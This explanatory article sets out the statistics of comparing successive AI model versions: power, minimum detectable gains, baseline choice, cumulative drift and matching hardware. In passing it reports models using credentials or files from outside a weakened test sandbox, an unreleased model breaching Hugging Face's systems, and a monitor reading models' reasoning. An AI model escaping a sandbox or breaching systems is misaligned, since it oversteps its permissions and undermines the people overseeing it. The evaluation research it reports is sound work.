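# Choosing baselines for detecting small gains between successive AI model versions

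## Why small gains between model versions are hard to detect

Developers of AI models release new versions every few months and have to say how each one differs from what came before. They usually give the new model and an older system, called the baseline, the same set of tasks and compare the results. A baseline can also be a condition without any AI model, such as people working with only a search engine. Almost any test will show the difference between a new model and a weak baseline, but the true difference from the strongest existing system, meaning the best model or tool previously available from any developer, is often only a few percentage points, and chance alone can produce a gap of that size.

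Two releases of November 2026 illustrate how small the gaps between models can be. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's model ranked first on a combined index of nine evaluations with 59 points, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were tied at 1502 points on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on anonymous answers. Their error margins were 8 and 5 points, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Given those margins, either model could be about nine points better than the other. Arena measures voters' preferences rather than models' capabilities,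 so the tie neither supports nor refutes Anthropic's announcement.

### What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share of tasks that the model solves. Because few people care about those tasks for their own sake, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. On this view, the score estimates the share of that population that the model would solve, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score.

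*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy carry more uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who says a new version is better at coding is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

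The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimated score or difference. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the standard error of the score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. A model that solves 72% of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so this one runs from about 63% to 81%. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, which accounts for most of the difficulty in detecting small gains.

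When two models attempt separate, independently drawn sets of tasks, the difference between their scores is less certain than either score alone, because both scores contain chance error. The square of the difference's standard error is the sum of the squares of the two scores' standard errors. If both models score near 70% on 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so a two-point lead is less than a third of the typical chance error.

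### Significance, power and the minimum detectable gain

To run a significance test, the analyst assumes that the two models are equally good and works out what gaps chance would then produce. The significance level is the probability of finding a significant difference when none exists. At the common two-sided 5% level, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

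A test's significance level limits false alarms, not misses. The risk of a miss depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it finds a true difference of a given size statistically significant. Power varies with that size, so the same test can almost always detect a gain of twenty points but rarely detect a gain of two.

The minimum detectable gain, here the smallest true difference that a test finds with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, is 2.8 standard errors of the difference. An observed gap is significant at that level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall below the threshold about half the time, so the test would reach significance in only about half of all attempts. For 80% power, the true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, because an estimate falls short of the truth by more than that in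 only 20% of cases. The minimum detectable gain varies considerably between benchmarks. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, gives averages over pairs of nine models that range from 0.8 points on one benchmark to 8.7 on another.

Statistical significance alone gives little assurance that a small gain is real. Two older open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that this gap is just significant at the 5% level under one standard test and just misses significance under another. HellaSwag has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

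*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends designing a test to detect the smallest gain that would alter the decision at hand, and warns against using the gain one hopes to report. If a customer would pay for a new model only when it solves five more tasks in a hundred, there is no use in paying for a test that can detect a gain of half a percentage point.

### The price of a strong baseline

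Setting the minimum detectable gain equal to the true difference d, and solving for the number of tasks, gives a simple rule for independent task sets:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here n is the number of tasks per model, p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of tasks that the two models solve, and 7.85 is the square of 2.80. The bracketed term changes little across mid-range scores, so n depends almost entirely on the difference d. Because d is squared, detecting a difference one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many tasks.

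If a new model truly solves 72% of tasks, detecting its gain over a baseline that solves 52% takes about 90 tasks per model, while detecting its gain over a baseline that solves 70% takes about 8,100. The required number of tasks is proportional to the bracket, which is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two models, divided by d², the squared difference between their solve rates. With the stronger baseline, the bracket falls only from 0.451 to 0.412, but d² falls from 0.04 to 0.0004.

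| Baseline solves | True gain of a model at 72% | Tasks per model |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 20 points | 90 |
| 62% | 10 points | 340 |
| 67% | 5 points | 1,300 |
| 70% | 2 points | 8,100 |
| 71% | 1 point | 32,000 |

The choice of baseline therefore determines both what question the test answers and how many tasks it needs. A tester with 90 tasks can find out whether the new model beats the weak system, but when the baseline is the strong system, which model scores higher is close to chance and the result will rarely be significant.

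Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. With 500 tasks per model, a test would detect the twenty-point gain almost every time and the two-point gain about 11% of the time. Even those 11% are misleading, because the observed gap has to exceed 5.6 points to be significant, so every significant result in favour of the new model shows a gain more than 2.8 times the true one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) described this problem in natural language processing, where underpowered experiments miss many real improvements, exaggerate those they detect, and occasionally get the direction wrong. If developers publish only their significant wins, the published gains will be too large on average, even if nobody has done anything improper.

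Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, include one difference that is easy to detect and one that is nearly impossible to detect. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points by the formula for independent sets, so the 8.3-point lead is around seven standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If those were the true rates,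 about 50 scenarios per model would be enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5.1, though the rule behind that estimate is rough when it predicts so few events. Distinguishing Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5 would take about 120,000 per model. Mythos 5.2 clearly behaves better than its predecessor on this test, but the test was too small to show whether it behaves better than Opus 5.5.

The main way to reduce the number of tasks needed is a paired comparison, in which both models attempt the same tasks and the analyst works with the difference on each task. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so much of the chance error cancels. Across 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15. With that reduction, the 70% against 72% example would still require nearly 3,800 tasks. Even with pairing, 11 of those 40 comparisons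 fell short of 80% power for the observed gap, as did 4 of the 9 comparisons between neighbours in the top ten of another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Smaller benchmarks are less able to detect small gaps. *PolyRoute* (2026), a set of 322 test items in twelve languages, can resolve only gaps of at least 3.6 points among its five best systems at a stricter 1% significance level, and the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points.

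Models also vary from one attempt to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who reports a single run of each version could announce a two-point gain or loss even if the model had not changed.

### Claiming a gain and ruling one out

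Developers compare model versions to support either the claim that the new model is better or the claim that it is no more dangerous, for instance that it gives no more help with a biological weapon than a model already in use. The arithmetic is the same for both claims, but the more serious mistake is different.

When a developer claims an improvement, the more serious error is a false alarm, because customers would pay to switch to a model that is no better. The ordinary significance test suits this case, since it requires the developer to prove the improvement and limits false alarms to 5%. When the purpose is to rule out a rise in a dangerous capability, the more serious error is missing a real rise, yet the ordinary test still assumes no change until a rise is proved. For example, if the share of dangerous tasks a model can solve has risen from 67% to 72%, a test with 100 tasks per model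 will find no significant difference in almost nine cases out of ten. If a developer takes "no significant difference" to mean "no increase", the weakest test, which is also the cheapest, will be the most likely to reassure them.

If two models each solve 70% of 500 separate tasks, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends 5.7 points in both directions, so the result is compatible with a five-point gain. To rule out a gain, the developer has to state in advance how large a gain would matter and then show that the true gain is smaller, as in a non-inferiority test.

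Small changes are also hard to detect in tests of harmful behaviour, where the rates being measured are much lower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight sets of safety prompts to detect a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Their power ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%, and reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test. These sets would often miss a doubling from 0.5% to 1% as well, because it is the same comparison in reverse. According to the paper, showing that one model's harm rate is below some ceiling is easier than comparing two models, so a set that is too small for the comparison can be large enough for the ceiling. A developer who has a defensible ceiling may not need the comparison.

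In practice, developers do argue from comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already judged very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. That judgment draws on many evaluations rather than one significance test, but it still depends on those evaluations being sensitive enough to show an increase. Such judgments also depend on the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls the model an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 but says it does not advance the company's capability frontier. Both statements can be true because the first compares the model with an older Sonnet and the second compares it with the larger Opus and Mythos models.

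Small increases can also add up. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce certain biology and chemistry work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but doubted that the method would identify a dangerous step in advance, because each new model brings another modest rise and nobody has said what number would be too high. Similarly, if five successive versions each gained two points on a set of dangerous tasks, rising from 62% to 72%, a test with 500 tasks per model would detect each step about one time in ten. It would detect the full ten-point rise more than nine times in ten, but only if the original model were still available for comparison.

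## Choosing the system to compare against

On the same benchmark, a new model can show a large gain or none at all, depending on which older system the tester picks. R&D World (2026) collected published scores for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Subtracting the older models' scores from that of Mythos 5 gives these leads, in percentage points:

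| Benchmark | Over GPT-5.5 | Over Opus 4.8 | Over Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 17.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 12.3 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| BrowseComp | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 6.3 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Humanity's Last Exam tests models on difficult questions written by experts, BrowseComp on finding hard-to-find facts on the web, and OSWorld-Verified on tasks on a computer desktop. The two companies published their scores separately, so different test conditions may explain part of the gap with GPT-5.5. Even so, someone could use the published numbers to show progress, by quoting 17.6 points, or to deny it, by quoting −0.4.

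### No AI at all

A baseline without an AI model shows how much AI changes what people can do. Researchers use it mainly in uplift studies, where a control group works with ordinary tools such as a search engine. It usually produces the largest difference of any baseline, which helps when a study has only a few dozen participants. Graders made this kind of comparison when they rated the biology and chemistry work of Mythos 5.2 at 15 expert days. Opus 5.5 had already reached more than half of that.

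If a study compares a new model only with a search engine, the measured effect includes gains that earlier models already provided. Suppose people succeed at 30% of tasks with a search engine, 57% with last year's model and 60% with the new one. The study will find a 30-point effect, although 27 of those points were available a year ago. That result is useful evidence about AI in general, but it helps very little in deciding what to do with the new release.

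A condition without AI is also harder to arrange than it used to be, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model in the lowest of three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if, among other possibilities, it gives minimal advantage over public information or search engines. The description sets no year for this comparison. The baseline gets stronger as AI output spreads through the web, so an unchanged model that would have given a clear advantage in 2022 could give very little in 2027.

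### The tools of a fixed year

Naming a fixed year for the baseline prevents that drift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, does this in its High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The year appears to represent the world before capable chatbots, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the framework elsewhere gives 2021 as an example when describing what people could do without frontier AI.

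The AI self-improvement thresholds use 2024 as the reference year. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. One test for the next level, Critical, is whether the model makes a generational improvement possible in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI gives the example of an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The cybersecurity thresholds have no reference year. A model is High there if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, but the date "existing" refers to is unclear.

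A threshold set relative to a fixed year keeps the same baseline as models improve. If OpenAI had instead required meaningful help relative to the best model already on sale, every release could fall short because each adds only a little to the one before. The threshold might then never be met, however capable the models became. The gap from a fixed year keeps growing as long as models improve, so even a small test can eventually detect it.

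The drawback is that the conditions of 2021 are hard to recreate. A tester in 2026 can forbid a control group to use chatbots, but giving it the search engines, websites and published papers of five years ago would take a lot of work. The way researchers worked in 2024 is even harder to recreate, because they have since learned to work with AI, and taking their tools away for a month would not bring back their old habits. A tester who wants to compare against their 2024 baseline has to rely on records from that year or on somebody's judgment.

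A fixed reference also becomes less useful once a model has passed the threshold. OpenAI treats both GPT-5.4 Thinking and the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking as High in biology and chemistry (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026), so the 2021 threshold no longer separates them. The next threshold, Critical, has no reference year in this area. A model reaches it if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat.

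Tier 2 of at least one later OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, repeats the wording about tools available in 2021. That framework has no equivalent of the 2024 baseline, because its loss-of-control tiers, which cover self-improvement, compare the model with expert humans and give no year. But the document supplements the Preparedness Framework rather than replacing it.

OpenAI may replace its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds to the company's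 newest model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so both reference years still seem to apply.

### The developer's previous version

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety, often compare the model with its predecessor. OpenAI names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline for GPT-5.4 Thinking because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. This comparison shows customers what will change if they upgrade and lets the developer check whether anything has got worse. It is also the easiest comparison to run fairly, because the developer has both models in house and can test them under the same settings, with safeguards off if necessary. This is rarely possible with a rival's model.

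Scores of successive versions tend to differ only slightly, and a new version can gain on one test while losing on another. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.8 points below GPT-5.2 Thinking. It lost 1.9 points on a harder variant and gained 2.1 on another variant, called Consensus. OpenAI's interpretation was that the new model is more precise when it already has enough context but worse at asking for information that may be missing, which is more useful for a doctor to know than any of the three scores.

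A predecessor can also be an unstable baseline. OpenAI took the older models' scores from the latest versions of those models, so they can differ slightly from the scores published at launch. This is the right choice for a customer choosing between the two models today, but it makes change over several years harder to track, because "GPT-5.2 Thinking" may mean one system in December and a slightly different one in March. A developer who wants a lasting reference has to store a dated copy of the model.

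Comparing a model only with its predecessor misleads readers more when a better model already existed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 called the model substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 "across the board", but comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 but fell short of Mythos 5. It was better than Opus 4.8 at finding software vulnerabilities, but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If Anthropic had reported only the comparison with Opus 4.8, readers would have seen offensive skill rise and might have thought no earlier model had reached that level. With only the Mythos 5 comparison, they would have missed that the Opus line had become more capable.

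### The strongest existing system from any developer

To show that a release can do something no existing system can, a developer has to compare it with the best system already available. That comparison is also the most likely to end in a statistical tie. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gives the two models 53 and 51 points on its intelligence index. Anthropic likewise made a weaker claim against a stronger baseline for one of its September 2026 models, Mythos 5.1. It reported that the model "substantially outperforms" Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity evaluations, but only that it meets or exceeds the stronger Mythos 5.

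The strongest system can differ from one task to the next. In the table from R&D World, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 8.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4 and Opus 4.8 scores 82.7, though GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own harness. A developer who picks one baseline from an overall ranking will therefore get an easy comparison on some benchmarks and a hard one on others. Comparing only against one's own products has a similar effect. For example, the capability frontier that Sonnet 5 did not advance was the frontier of Anthropic's own models.

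Using the top score from a leaderboard as the baseline can also understate the new model's gain. Suppose five models are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points. The highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, because the tester has picked the luckiest model. A new model with a true gain of two points would tend to look slightly worse than the baseline. The tester can avoid this by using the leaderboard only to choose the baseline, then running that system again alongside the new one.

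The choice of baseline also depends on who can use the existing system. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 poses no more risk than Mythos 5 in chemistry and biology, but it calls Fable 5, not Mythos 5, its most capable general-access model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying weights, and R&D World notes that Fable 5 hands the task to Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier fires. Mythos 5 is a sensible baseline for deciding whether Opus 5 has crossed a capability threshold. To measure what the release adds for a malicious member of the public, a tester would have to compare Opus 5 with what that person could already use, including its safeguards.

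### How weak baselines inflate progress

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, counted how often articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow choose a baseline that is too easy to beat. These articles usually claim that the new method is faster than standard numerical software. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat a standard method, and 60 of those (79%) had used a weak baseline.

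McGreivy and Hakim called a baseline weak if it broke either of two rules. First, both methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver runs faster when its user accepts a less accurate answer, so without this rule a solver could appear many times faster than itself. Second, the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved. They then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten articles. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the weaker one, and in seven it outperformed the machine-learning method.

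Articles with a fair baseline tended to report smaller improvements, so the largest claimed improvements were the least trustworthy. Three articles reported the result against a weaker baseline in the abstract and the result against a stronger one only in the results section or the appendix. The 79% depends on two people's judgment, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The ten repeated comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Neither number measures how often AI developers make these mistakes, but both mistakes are easy to make with AI models. A developer can give the new model more computing time than the old one, or leave the best rival out of the table.

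*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat, Webber and Zobel, 2009) found a similar problem in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. The study covered results on shared test collections from papers at two leading conferences, from 1998 to 2008 at one and 2004 to 2008 at the other. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little evidence that the technology had improved over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system originally entered for the same collections, and only a handful of experiments beat the best original automatic system. A field can report significant gains for ten years and make little progress if each paper compares its system with a weak baseline.

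### Small steps that add up

Comparing each release only with the previous one creates the opposite danger, the unnoticed build-up in the earlier example of five two-point gains. Suppose that the developer has a somewhat more precise test, with a standard error of two points for any comparison between two versions. Each step is then one standard error in size, so luck has to supply the other 0.96 needed for significance, which happens in about 17% of tests. The gain over the original model grows with each release while the standard error stays the same:

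| Releases since the original | True total gain | Chance of detecting the latest step | Chance of detecting the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 points | 17% | 52% |
| 3 | 6 points | 17% | 85% |
| 4 | 8 points | 17% | 98% |
| 5 | 10 points | 17% | 99.9% |

If the developer runs each of the five step-by-step comparisons afresh, there is a 39% chance that none of them is significant, even though the models have gained ten points in total. Adding up the five measured changes helps only somewhat, because their errors accumulate too. The standard error of the sum is 2 × √5, or about 4.5 points, so the total would be significant only about 61% of the time. Testing the fifth version directly against the original is much better, provided that the benchmark is neither too hard for the old model nor too easy for the new one.

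Comparing a model with several earlier versions can also reveal a change of direction. OpenAI tested how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. On average, GPT-5.4 Thinking did somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking but slightly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, so a comparison with only its immediate predecessor would have shown a small improvement. OpenAI inspected the two groups of tests with the largest declines and concluded that faulty grading probably explained much of them, so the decline since GPT-5 Thinking may be smaller than it appears. The company plans to leave the faulty tests out of future system cards until it has repaired them, which is reasonable but will make later averages harder to compare with these.

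Verbal ratings can also hide small steps, because a scale with few levels doesn't show them until they add up to a change of level. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anyone who read only the rating would have missed the increase. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so this was not an example of small measured steps adding up to a new level.

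Drug regulators face the same problem. A new drug can often win approval by passing a non-inferiority test against an existing one, which allows it to be worse by up to a fixed margin. If each approved drug then serves as the control for the next, a series of slightly worse drugs can all pass, which statisticians call biocreep. With a margin of three points, the fifth new drug could be as much as 15 points worse than the original. The international guideline ICH E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), warns that two drugs can also look equal because the trial was unable to tell a good drug from a bad one. Comparing the new drug with both the existing drug and a placebo in the same trial guards against both problems, because the placebo does not get worse from one trial to the next. Doctors often cannot give seriously ill patients a placebo, but an AI developer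 can run an old model again without harming anyone.

### What a release adds and how far models have come

The argument for a moving baseline is that the developer is deciding whether to release one particular model. If an equally capable model is already on sale elsewhere, holding the new one back prevents little harm and deprives people of its benefits. The Preparedness Framework allows for this argument, even though some of its thresholds have fixed reference years. When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own. It must disclose the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

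Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, who said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI's conditions make such a race less likely but don't rule it out. The company has to stay above its rival's level of protection, which the rival chooses. The condition about overall risk also applies to one adjustment at a time, so several companies could each make a small adjustment, correctly judge their own contribution to be minor, and together raise the risk a great deal.

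A fixed reference shows that total. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on biosecurity needs to know how much more a novice can do now than a few years ago, but not how much each release contributed. The total is a poor guide, however, to what a developer should do with its latest model. In the example of five releases, holding back the fifth would still leave novices with the eight points, out of ten, that the first four provide.

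Developers should therefore report both. On automated benchmarks, this only requires running one more model. It is much more expensive in studies with human participants, because each additional group needs its own participants. OpenAI compared three generations on a new test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking were both substantially more robust than GPT-5.1 Thinking, and the improvement from 5.1 to 5.2 was larger than the one from 5.2 to 5.4. If OpenAI had compared only 5.2 and 5.4, readers would not know that most of the progress came one release earlier.

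Anthropic publishes a system card with each release to explain how the model changes the company's latest risk assessment, and periodically publishes a Risk Report that assesses all its current models together. The Risk Report can catch accumulated change only if it includes new measurements against a fixed baseline. If it only combined the system cards' conclusions, it would omit any small changes missing from the cards.

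Using several baselines gives a developer more chances to find a flattering result. If a new model is no better than any of four baselines, the chance that at least one comparison comes out significant can reach 20%, instead of 5% with a single baseline. The developer should name the main baseline before testing and publish the other comparisons however they turn out. The fixed reference should be a model that testers will still be able to run in several years. Companies update and withdraw their commercial models, so an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, is usually the safer choice.

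## Giving the old and new versions the same test conditions

The easiest way to get an older baseline model's score is to copy the one its developer published, but that score depends on the tasks, software, hardware and settings of the original test as well as on the model. If the new version is tested under different conditions, the gap between the two scores reflects changes in both the model and the conditions, and the tester usually can't separate their effects afterwards.

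A larger test does not solve this, because it reduces chance errors but leaves a two-point advantage from better hardware unchanged. Evaluators using the earlier test of 8,100 tasks per model, which is large enough to detect a two-point gain, would be just as likely to mistake a two-point hardware advantage for a better model.

### Why a published score is a poor baseline

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published a table comparing GPT-6 Astra with older models, then changed some of the numbers. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6%, but the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and later rose to 83%. Astra's lead therefore went from 9.8 points to 19.6, then to 14.6. Anyone who took the baseline from that table would have calculated a different gain depending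 on when they copied it.

Another change in the table was in how much reasoning the baseline was allowed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on a test called ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. That score could be the right baseline for studying the model's limits, and the lower one for a customer deciding whether to upgrade. In both cases, the new model has to run at a matching reasoning level.

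Tasks can also change while keeping their names. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench kept the 89 tasks of version 2.0 but repaired 28 of them. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench*, nine needed repair because outside software they relied on had changed. A model that attempted those nine tasks at different times may have faced different problems.

People copy published baseline scores because rerunning the baseline costs money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs of Astra on a benchmark of puzzle games, each costing between about $17,000 and $50,000. A tester who cannot afford two full runs would do better to run both models on fewer tasks than to copy a published score. The smaller test has a larger standard error, but the tester can calculate it, unlike the error from unknown differences in conditions.

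### Running both versions together

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Before either model starts, the tester freezes the task set, the grader (the program or model that marks the answers), the harness, the prompts, the tools, the limits on time and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and the hardware.
2. The tester selects a dated copy of each model and writes down its reasoning level and other settings.
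3. Both versions attempt the tasks over the same days, in a random order that mixes old and new.
4. The testing software saves the version of every component alongside each result, and keeps the models' full answers.
5. Before calculating the difference, the software compares the two records. If anything other than the model differs, it refuses to give a result.

The third step matters because AI services do not run at a constant speed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's success rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though Anthropic has not formally measured the effect. Basedash, which sells data-analysis software, found that the same model can produce text 30% more slowly on a Tuesday than on the previous Friday. If the old version runs on Friday and the new one on Tuesday, the new version may run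 out of time on tasks it could have solved. If the tester mixes the two versions' runs, slow periods affect both about equally.

Basedash has automated the fifth step for the benchmark it uses to test its own chat agent. Its comparison program stops with an explanation if the benchmark version, the test data or the grading model differs between the two runs. By default, the program compares each new run with a stored baseline run. This is cheaper than rerunning the baseline, but it means the two runs happen on different days. The program therefore hides the raw timings if the provider's speed has changed by more than 15%, and it has an optional mode that runs both versions in the same period.

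If the old version can no longer be run but its tasks, harness and grader are still available, the tester can run the new model under the old conditions. Rerunning a third model that has a published score from the same period helps check that those conditions have been recreated accurately. If the third model now beats its old score by more than chance would explain, the recreated conditions are easier than the originals, and the old version's published score is too low to serve as a baseline.

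### How much hardware can change a score

Anthropic's article reports an experiment that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster gave each task exactly the memory and processing power the benchmark recommends for it, and stopped any task that used more, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

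Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate ended six percentage points higher. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

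Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four points because the extra memory let the model use methods that would not otherwise have worked, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

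Even identical hardware can favour one model. When a task requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of Python packages and run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. If only the new version installs the packages, it could lose to its predecessor under a low memory limit and beat it under a high one. A developer who sees a small gain should therefore check whether it survives at a second resource setting.

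The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, which Anthropic expected because these tasks need fewer resources. When Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Other Claude models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench to varying degrees, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other developers.

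Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. This rule of thumb addresses one source of error. A 4-point lead could still come from hardware if one model ran under strict limits and the other under none. Even on matched hardware, it could come from chance, especially with only 89 tasks.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark maintainers set two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher ceiling at which the system stops the task. The gap between them should be small enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the guaranteed amount met that condition (p = 0.40). That result does not prove that the extra resources had no effect, and Anthropic saw scores vary by just under two points across the moderate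 settings. A tester looking for a two-point gain should therefore still give both versions exactly the same resources.

### What Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, adopted Anthropic's method. The maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose settings that did not affect the results. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models now rarely or never reach. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments. Anthropic is also one of several AI companies that help pay for the leaderboard runs.

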